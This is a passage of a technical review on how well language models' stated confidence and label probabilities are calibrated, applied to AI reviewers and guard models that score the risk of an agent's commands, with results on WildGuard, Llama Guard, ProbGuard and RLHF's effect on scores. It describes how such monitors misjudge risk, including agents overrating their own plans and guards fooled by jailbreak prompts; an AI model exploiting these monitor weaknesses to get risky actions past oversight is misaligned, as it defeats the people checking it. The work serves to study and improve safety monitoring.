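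The crowding also makes stated confidence change little with difficulty. Qwen3-8B got 59% of answers right across eight maths benchmarks, with an ECE of 34%, and 45% across eight general ones, with an ECE of 47%. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, as the crowding suggests, its average stated confidence was about 94% on the maths benchmarks and 92% on the general ones. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the general benchmarks, while confidence was only one or two points lower. Wang, Luo and colleagues show that rewarding better numbers in training has little effect on values the model hardly ever writes.

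Cacioli found even stronger crowding in seven small instruction-tuned models, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance. On 524 trivia questions, the models stated a confidence of 95 or higher an average of 92% of the time. Two of them, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never gave a number below 50. The study used one short prompt and compressed versions of the models, so a more careful prompt might do better.

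Larger models also tend to repeat a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common confidence scores made up 78–92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions.

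If a reviewer's confidence is always 95% or more, the conversion formula gives every command a risk score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, even if many of the commands are doubtful. Asking for the risk directly allows scores in between, but none of these studies tested whether models use the middle of a risk scale more than the middle of a confidence scale.

Changing the scale helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how well a high cut-off on the stated number separated right from wrong answers, in units of standard deviations. A scale of 0 to 20 separated them better than 0 to 100 for all six models and a seventh they added, with separation rising from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 1.34 for Qwen3-30B. For risk scores, however, the coarser scale can't express any risk between 0 and 5%. Restricting the range to 60 to 100 made things worse. The stated numbers still clustered near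 100, and GPT-5.2's separation fell to 1.38.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

A stated number also depends on whose answer the model is rating. Chat models receive a conversation as turns marked as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on all four options of each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

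They measured confidence with stated percentages, with the seven phrases, and with a token-probability score: the probability of the token "true" after asking whether the answer is correct. All three were higher when the answer appeared as the model's own:

| How confidence was measured | Average increase, six open-weight models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.158 | 0.076 |
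| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| Phrase | 0.268 | 0.222 |

The increase varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for Qwen3-30B. The effect also appeared on maths problems, questions about misconceptions, and MMLU questions without answer options. Reading token probabilities does not remove the effect, although it reduced the average effect on MMLU.

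Moving the answer to the user's message also improved calibration. On MMLU, average ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.43 for stated percentages and from 0.50 to 0.24 for phrases. These errors are large partly because three of the four answers the models rated were wrong.

Two features of the design make the effect harder to interpret. The wording changed along with the position, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some extra confidence in one's own answers is also reasonable in normal use, because an answer in the assistant's turn is usually one the model chose. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly on 69% of these questions, while an option picked at random is right 25% of the time. But the experiment put every option in the assistant's turn, so the position was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

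An agent may be too confident in its own plan. Suppose the agent that proposed the deletion rates it as safe with 90% confidence, which converts to a risk of 0.10. If the full 18-point average difference carried over, the same model would give the command 72% if it appeared in a user's message, and the risk score would be 0.28. This is an extrapolation, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested answers to questions, not plans. As an easy precaution, the company can start a new conversation, put the proposed command in the user's message, and avoid calling it "your plan".

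### What goes on inside the model

A model's stated confidence can be wrong because the model has no information about its own accuracy, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when writing the number. Miao and Ungar argue for the second explanation, based on experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families.

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called its hidden state. Miao and Ungar had a model answer each question 50 times and counted how often it was right. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. They fitted another probe to predict stated confidence, using a prompt that asked only for confidence. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55%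 of the variance in accuracy and up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

The weights of each probe point in some direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two sets of weights $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 at every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the two probes were about as unrelated as two random directions.

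Probes with different weights can still use overlapping information, so Miao and Ungar also removed whole sets of directions. After they removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy, a probe for stated confidence still explained 96–99% as much variance as before. In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72–96% of its explained variance. The overlap is therefore small, but at some layers it isn't negligible.

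The relationship also changes with the prompt. Using a different method, which compares average hidden states for high and low values, Miao and Ungar found a similarity of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence. When it also asked for a solution, the similarity reached −0.63. They call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect", but the name is a little misleading because their combined prompt asks for the number before the solution, and they read the hidden state before the model had written anything. The result shows that requesting both tasks matters, but not how written reasoning affects a number that comes after it.

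To test whether the confidence direction controls the stated number, the researchers first asked the same questions with eleven prompts, some of which told the model to be very unsure of itself. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state behind confidences below 25% from the average behind those above 75%. They then changed the hidden state while the model was writing by adding or subtracting a multiple of the resulting direction, which is called steering. On the same maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward steering and 86% with the strongest upward steering. A direction found on maths problems also worked on other subjects, though in Qwen2.5-7B it moved confidence on MMLU only from 58% to 69% across the whole range of steering strengths.

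Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question. On maths problems, the ECE of the stated confidences fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. This supports their claim that the models had usable information that their stated confidences didn't reflect. However, steering is an indirect way to score risk, because it requires access to hidden states and questions with known answers to train the probe, and anyone who has both can use the probe's prediction directly.

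### Imitation or information?

One could argue that a stated number only imitates how people talk about certainty. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues made a weaker claim in 2024, that imitation might explain overconfidence. The models' frequent use of round numbers is consistent with this idea. In Dai and Wang's tests, 94% of GPT-5.2's confidence scores on the 0–100 scale were multiples of five. When they asked for a number from 3 to 38, 58% were still multiples of five, and 9% of replies fell clearly outside the range.

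But a stated number that didn't depend on the question would have an AUROC of 0.5 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and the six models in Dai and Wang's main tests scored between 0.74 and 0.88. Even Cacioli's small models scored between 0.53 and 0.68, though most of their replies were at the top of the scale.

More sophisticated imitation could explain some of this. People express less confidence about hard questions, so a model could learn, without assessing its own answer, to write lower numbers for questions that look hard. Cacioli found that average confidence was lower on harder questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50, which is compatible with this explanation.

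*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can assess an answer before it reads a request to rate it. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to choose a confidence phrase. At the line break straight after the answer, the model had not yet read any request to rate that answer. When they replaced the hidden state there with one from a question on which the model had low confidence, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Replacing it with one from another high-confidence question had much less effect. In a version with a shorter prompt, they blocked the model from attending to parts of the text when it stated its confidence. Blocking the line break had more effect than a control, but blocking the question and answer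 did not. The model had apparently assessed its answer as it finished reading it, and used that assessment later.

The answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the hidden state at the line break, so the assessment was not just a summary of those probabilities. Cacioli also found that token probabilities hardly predicted stated confidence, but that result is less informative because the stated numbers barely varied. A stated score may therefore add information to a token-probability score, though it isn't necessarily better. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of its answer tokens.

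Kumaran and colleagues call the process a sophisticated self-evaluation, which seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding of unrelated directions. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Gemma 3 27B is about four times the size of the models Miao and Ungar used, and it rated an answer it could see, while their confidence-only prompt asked for a forecast with no answer to inspect. A stated number could also come from a real internal assessment and still leave out much of what the model could have used. On balance, stated confidence doesn't look like pure imitation, but it is better treated as a rough ranking than as a literal probability.

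All of this evidence concerns questions with known answers, where the model may have learned the relevant facts in training. A reviewer may likewise have learned that unchecked deletions are often dangerous, and its stated risk could reflect that, but it can't have learned in training whether this particular company has a backup.

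## Which score is better calibrated?

Cruz and colleagues compared both kinds of score on the same census questions, where the facts in the prompt don't settle the answer. In instruction-tuned models, stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than label probabilities but slightly worse at ranking people.

Evidence on harm is thinner, because most studies of guard models measure only token-probability scores. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, measuring both token-probability and verbalized scores for the risk of harmful text. The verbalized scores were also better calibrated there, though by a smaller and less consistent margin.

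### Census answers as outcomes

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, and GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version. In the main task, the models predicted whether an employed US resident earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. The test set had 160,000 people from the 2018 survey, 37% of whom earned more than $50,000.

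The token-probability score came from the probabilities of the answers A and B. The stated score came from a prompt for the probability that the person's income was above $50,000. The program started the answer with "0." and then took the most probable numeric token twice in a row. The table shows the results on the income task for seven of the models.

| Model | ECE, A/B | ECE, stated | Brier, A/B | Brier, stated | AUROC, A/B | AUROC, stated |
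|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Yi 34B, tuned | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
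| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Stated numbers had a lower ECE in eight of the nine tuned models, counting GPT-4o mini. Yi 34B was the exception. The improvement ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3 70B to 0.35 for Gemma 2B.

Poor calibration can make a Brier score much worse. Giving everyone a score of 0.37 would produce a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63, or about 0.233. GPT-4o mini's A/B scores did slightly worse than that, even though they ranked people well. The same was true of four other tuned models. GPT-4o mini's stated scores did much better, and beat a logistic regression (Brier score 0.18) that Cruz and colleagues fitted to 1.5 million census records. Gradient-boosted decision trees fitted to the same records reached 0.13.

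The small loss in ranking probably comes from ties. The stated scores took only a handful of values, so many people received the same score, while the A/B probabilities varied almost continuously. An operator with enough recorded outcomes might therefore prefer to recalibrate the A/B scores instead of using the stated ones. For GPT-4o mini, the difference in AUROC is only 0.02, so the choice matters mainly when the threshold is strict.

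### Other outcomes, and a trap in the averages

Cruz and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other facts from the survey. These are the averages over the nine tuned models:

| What the models predicted | ECE, A/B | ECE, stated | AUROC, A/B | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Employment | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Change of address in the past year | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
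| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Public health insurance | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Across the five tasks, verbalized scores had a lower ECE than token-probability scores in 38 of the 45 combinations of tuned model and task. They had a higher ECE in six, four of which involved Yi 34B.

However, some of this improvement is useless. On the change-of-address task, the stated scores had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2B's ECE fell from 0.73 to 0.02, the lowest of any tuned model on any task, but its AUROC was 0.50 and its Brier score was 0.20, about what a constant score equal to the overall rate would get.

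Good calibration on one task didn't carry over to another. GPT-4o mini's stated scores had an ECE of 0.05 on income and 0.23 on employment. The tuned Llama 3 70B had the opposite pattern, with 0.25 on income and 0.05 on employment.

Results were mixed among base models. On the income task, verbalized scores had lower ECE than token-probability scores for five of the eight models and higher ECE for three, and average ECE was about 0.20 for both.

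### Too cautious before tuning, too certain after

To find out in which direction the scores were wrong, Cruz and colleagues calculated a confidence bias. They took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, as in confidence-ECE, but kept its sign:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m\bigr)$$

Because the gaps keep their signs, the binning does not affect their sum, which equals average confidence minus overall accuracy. The sum is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

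With A/B answers, tuning made Llama 3 70B's scores much more extreme without improving its predictions. The base model was underconfident by 7 percentage points, and the tuned model was overconfident by 22. Accuracy was 70% before tuning and 69% after, so average confidence must have risen from about 63% to about 91%. AUROC was 0.86 for both models.

The other models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Token-probability scores from base models clustered around 0.5, while those from tuned models were often near 0 or 1. When the models stated their estimates as numbers, this difference largely disappeared and even reversed somewhat. Base models then tended to be overconfident, while tuned models had a bias close to zero on average.

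A model can have a small bias and still be poorly calibrated. The base version of Llama 3 70B had a confidence bias of only −0.07 but an ECE of 0.20. This is partly because confidence bias, like confidence-ECE, does not measure whether a model leans towards one of the two answers.

Cruz and colleagues also checked whether the extreme A/B scores reflected strong evidence. They gave Mixtral 8x7B two facts about each person, place of birth and race, and then added two more at a time. No model could predict income well from the first two facts, so good scores would have been fairly close to 0.37. Both the base and tuned versions were less confident with fewer facts. But across the different amounts of evidence, the standard deviation of the scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the tuned model.

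More facts improved ranking in nearly all the Llama, Mistral and Mixtral models tested this way, but they didn't improve calibration, which tended to get worse in the Mistral family. If reviewers of commands behave similarly, telling them more about the company's systems would help them rank commands by risk, but someone would still have to check what actual risk a score of 0.8 corresponds to.

A/B scores also differed between groups, most of all in the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. These models gave Black respondents scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than those of Asian respondents with the same actual frequency of high income. GPT-4o mini's stated numbers reduced both the differences between groups and the overall error.

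This result is from 2024 and concerns income and similar facts, not harm, and none of the models is current. The finding most likely to carry over is that extreme label probabilities from a tuned chat model are weak evidence that the outcome is nearly certain. The improvement from asking the model to state a number varied too much between models and tasks to assume a similar improvement for a new model or task.

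### Choosing an answer and estimating a chance

Choosing an answer and estimating its probability are different tasks. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that they call for different distributions, so poor calibration of label probabilities should not be surprising.

Suppose a reviewer's best estimate is a 70% chance that the deletion loses data, and its training rewards correct verdicts. If it always writes "unsafe", it is right 70% of the time. If it writes "unsafe" in 70% of runs and "safe" in the rest, it is right only 58% of the time:

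$$0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$$

The best policy is to give "unsafe" a probability of 1, which would make the token-probability score 1 even though the reviewer's estimate is 0.7. If asked for a number, the reviewer can still report 0.7.

This explanation fits the tuned models in the census study well. It explains less about the base models, because their A/B scores were still off by about 0.20 on average even though their training favours matching frequencies.

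Studies of question answering have not settled the matter either. According to Kim and Kang, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers. Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities were better for less common questions, and in the same year Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers was better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang report that which score appears better can depend on how researchers measure the comparison, even when the answers are the same. The census result therefore doesn't show that stated numbers are better in general.

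### Guard models against annotators' labels

The main calibration studies of guard models measure how far a guard's label probabilities are from annotators' verdicts on harm. They don't collect stated scores, so they don't show whether those would be closer.

The nine guards that Liu and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated overall. WildGuard had the best average ECE on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the best on assistants' responses, at 11.4%. The other guards averaged 16% to 29% on prompts and 17% to 28% on responses. On one set of prompts, WildGuard, Llama-Guard and Llama-Guard3 gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

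WildGuard had the best average calibration, but its ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. On responses to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training), its ECE was 9.2% when Qwen had written the response and 37.3% when Koala had, although some of these subsets are small. A reviewer's calibration may also change when an operator switches to a new agent, since the reviewer would then be reading commands in a different style.

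Jailbreaks also affected how well the guards judged the prompts themselves. WildGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 92.8% on jailbreak prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues rightly present this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. But unless the two figures come from different cases, most of the ECE must come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to confidence-ECE than the share of wrong verdicts.

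Some of the miscalibration arises because guards don't always judge the text they are supposed to judge. Liu and colleagues replaced the assistant's response with a single space, which can't be harmful, and asked guards in the Llama-Guard family to classify it. Llama-Guard3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones, so the user's request strongly affected its verdict on the response. A reviewer with this flaw might block a harmless command because the request that led to it sounded dangerous.

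### Repairs that don't travel

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores. One method, temperature scaling, adjusts the temperature to fit cases with known labels. They chose each guard's temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. The largest improvement for any guard, on prompts or responses, was about three percentage points, and MD-Judge's ECE on responses rose by the same amount.

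Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled cases. It runs the guard on a blank input and treats any difference between the label probabilities as bias. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5% for a blank prompt, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199. This raises a risk score of 0.01 to about 0.67. The correction reduced WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a dataset of harmful requests, but increased it from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation dataset and from 14.4% to 24.1% on average over all prompt datasets.

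Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for the other five guards by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but none of the methods came close to fixing the miscalibration. A correction fitted to a different population may not help, and one made without any data can make calibration worse.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, found a similar problem when they trained separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct. They left out one of 13 safety and security datasets at a time and tested on it. On the unseen datasets, the predicted probabilities could still separate better verdicts from worse ones even where calibration had deteriorated. These datasets included instructions that attackers had hidden in documents, which agents face more often than ordinary chatbots do. The guards themselves were often wrong. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, gave the correct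 verdict 68% of the time and missed 46% of the cases it should have flagged.

### Newer guards

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared the calibration of 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven benchmarks that they had kept out of LLaDA-Guard's training. Some of the results were:

| Guard model | Average ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 |
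| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 |

Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 models at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but seven others had a lower average ECE. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, Qwen3Guard 8B and WildGuard both had an ECE of about 24%.

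ECE also hides how badly a guard fails when it is confident and wrong. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard, another guard in the comparison, had nearly the same average ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but their average cross-entropy losses were 1.69 and 0.50. This loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so the difference suggests that Llama Guard 4 made more errors with extreme confidence. Such errors matter more than ECE to someone who plans to let every command scored below 0.01 run unchecked.

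LLaDA-Guard doesn't compute its score from the probability of a label. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. To score a prompt, it hides some of the words and measures how well it can restore them when told that the prompt is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. The difference in log probability becomes the risk score:

$$d=\log P(x\mid \text{unsafe})-\log P(x\mid \text{safe}),\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

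The conversion from $d$ to $s$ assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe and the two likelihoods are accurate, a score of 0.9 means a risk of about 8%.

It is unclear whether this method is the reason for LLaDA-Guard's better calibration. Lek and colleagues also tried the usual method, predicting the label directly, with the same trained weights. It did worse on F1 and ranking, but they didn't publish calibration results for that comparison. LLaDA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is also small, and Llama Guard 3 had a lower ECE on two of the seven benchmarks.

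Small differences in ECE deserve caution in any case. Lek and colleagues tested two of the guards that Liu and colleagues had tested, on four datasets with the same names, and got consistently lower values:

| Dataset | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Lek | Llama Guard 3, Liu | Llama Guard 3, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 7.7% |
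| XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% | 32.3% | 26.6% |

Differences in prompt templates, dataset versions or how ECE was calculated could be responsible. Whatever the reason, an ECE of 10% from one study is not clearly better than 15% from another.

### Both scores on harmful text

In a different setup, Huang and colleagues let a model begin its reply to a prompt, stopped it after a few tokens, and asked how likely the full reply was to be unsafe. The same beginning can lead to a refusal in one run and to dangerous instructions in another, so the correct answer is a real probability.

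They estimated this probability by sampling. From each stopping point, the model continued 16 times at a temperature of 1, for up to 512 tokens each time. A judge model labelled every finished reply, and the share of unsafe replies became the correct risk score:

$$\tilde{C}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16}J(R_n)$$

Here $J(R_n)$ is 1 if the judge labels the $n$th reply unsafe and 0 otherwise. If five of the 16 replies are unsafe, the correct score is 0.31.

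Among the 13 existing methods that Huang and colleagues tested were a stated number and P(True), which reads the probability of the token "True" after asking whether a claim is true. They used 1,000 prompts from each of three safety datasets and stopped the replies after ten tokens. Averaged over the datasets, the errors were:

| Model whose reply was at risk | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated | Brier, P(True) | Brier, stated |
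|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The stated number had the lower Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the lower ECE in seven. This result, where the outcome is harmful text, is in the same direction as the census result.

The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the difference comes from Gemma 2, and any score close to zero would have done well for that model if it seldom wrote anything unsafe. For both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, the two scores had nearly the same Brier score on one dataset, S-Eval, and P(True) had a slightly lower ECE. Both scores were poorly calibrated for these two models. The study used the two methods as baselines and didn't search for the best prompt for either.

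The outcomes also depend on which judge labels the replies. Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, which agreed with the human annotations on 94% of a test set in which half of the replies were unsafe. GPT-5 agreed on only 79%, because it flagged 41% of the replies that annotators had called safe. With GPT-5 as the judge, about 70% of the replies would have been labeled unsafe instead of 50%. A score that was perfectly calibrated to one judge would therefore be off by about 20 percentage points on average for the other.

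### Training on frequencies

The study's main purpose was to introduce ProbGuard, a guard that learns to predict the sampled frequencies. Its input is the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens, with their probabilities, at each of the first few positions in the reply. Its ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.099 across the nine combinations, compared with 0.054 to 0.375 for stated numbers. Averaged over all nine, its ECE was 72% lower and its Brier score 80% lower than those of the best existing method.

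This comparison favours ProbGuard. It was trained on different prompts from the same three datasets, with labels from the same judge. The other methods had no such training, and several were built to evaluate finished replies, not the first ten tokens.

Most of ProbGuard's improvement apparently comes from training the guard to predict how often harm follows, instead of giving it one label per case, although Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the token probabilities that ProbGuard reads. They also trained a version that saw only the tokens the model had actually written. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, this version's Brier score was 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full version and 0.115 for the best existing method, and its ECE was slightly lower than the full version's. Reading the probabilities helped more for Llama 3 8B, where ECE was 0.041 without them and 0.028 with them.

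A risk estimate from 16 samples is a fairly coarse target, with a standard error of 0.125 when the true risk is 0.5. The 16-sample estimates led to a different verdict from the 128-sample estimates in 3.6% of cases. This is tolerable for training, since errors average out over many examples.

An operator could in principle use the same method to produce risk scores for agents, by copying a system's state into a sandbox, letting the agent continue 16 times, and counting the runs that end in damage. That would measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs, but not the uncertainty about the backup, since all 16 copies would be alike in that respect.

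## What does preference fine-tuning do to each score?

Preference fine-tuning tends to make both kinds of score overconfident. It pushes label probabilities towards 0 and 1, which fits the difference between base and tuned models on the census questions, and it raises the confidence that models state. Other training can partly correct this overconfidence if the reward depends on how accurate the score is. Nearly all the evidence comes from question answering, where the score predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. Only one of the training studies used texts that annotators had labelled safe or unsafe.

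### Early evidence from chat models

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities of the answer letters. The largest base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated, and worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration significantly worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked miscalibrated, but reading their probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 fixed most of the problem. Calibration plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed a similar contrast between the model before and after post-training.

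Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether a stated probability could avoid the problem. Several providers did not offer token probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the model's probability. They compared this with the probability the model wrote next to its answer. The table gives the ECE on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science exam questions (SciQ).

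| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 |

The stated number had the lower ECE in eight of the ten comparisons. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped much more on the science questions, where ECE fell to 0.065 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.056 for GPT-4.

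However, stated numbers did not always contain more information. When Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to each score before computing Brier scores, the sampled probability did better on TriviaQA for four of the five models, so its main problem on trivia was its scale. The stated number still did better for all five models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Why a reward makes label probabilities extreme

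A reward can distort a calibrated label probability, as a short calculation shows. RLHF usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the reviewer of the deletion writes only "unsafe" or "safe". Let $p_0$ be the probability of "unsafe" before tuning and $p$ the probability afterwards, and let $R_u$ and $R_s$ be the average rewards for the two verdicts on this text. Training then maximizes

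$$J(p)=pR_u+(1-p)R_s-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{R_u-R_s}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of "unsafe", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "safe". Tuning adds the difference in expected reward, divided by β, to the old log-odds.

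Now suppose that "unsafe" is the right verdict for 70% of such texts and that the model starts with a calibrated score of 0.70, which is a log-odds of 0.85. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so "unsafe" earns 0.7 on average and "safe" earns 0.3. If β is 0.1, tuning adds 0.4/0.1 = 4 to the log-odds. The new log-odds are 4.85, which is a probability of about 0.99. The same calculation gives these scores for other starting points:

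| Calibrated score before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |

Only the ratio of the reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With no penalty (β = 0), the best policy gives the likelier verdict a probability of 1.

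The calculation assumes that the old score is calibrated, that the reward depends only on the verdict, that the rewards are right on average about which verdicts were correct, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, and real rewards also depend on tone and explanations. The 0.99 therefore illustrates the direction of the effect and how large it can be, but it isn't a forecast for any particular model.

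Under these assumptions, tuning preserves the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same while calibration gets worse. The tuned Llama 3 70B showed this pattern on the census income task. The calculation may also explain why a higher temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. For scores near 0.5, the shift is roughly proportional to the old log-odds, so tuning multiplies the log-odds by about 1 + 1/(2β). With β at 0.1 that factor is 6, and a temperature of 6 brings the 0.99 back to 0.69. The correction is less accurate for scores further from 0.5. For example, a score that started at 0.90 comes back as 0.85.

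A single temperature works less well if fine-tuning shifts some tokens' probabilities more than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by predicting a separate temperature for every token. The paper reports that this improved calibration after RLHF by 10–50% over earlier correction methods on three language benchmarks.

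The distortion can also push scores in one direction. Suppose raters particularly dislike missed dangers, so a wrong "safe" earns −1 instead of 0. For a text with a 40% chance of being unsafe, "unsafe" earns 0.4 on average and "safe" earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With β at 0.1, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.83. Favoring "unsafe" may be a sensible policy for verdicts, but a company that reads 0.83 as the chance of harm would overestimate it by a factor of about two. If raters are strict about deletions and lenient about emails, scores for the two kinds of action shift by different amounts, which can change their ranking.

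### Why stated numbers rise as well

The formula applies to any choice between outputs, including whether to write "95" or "70". If the reward model scores the reply with "95" 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of "95" over "70" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This would happen even if the reward had nothing to do with whether the confidence was justified.

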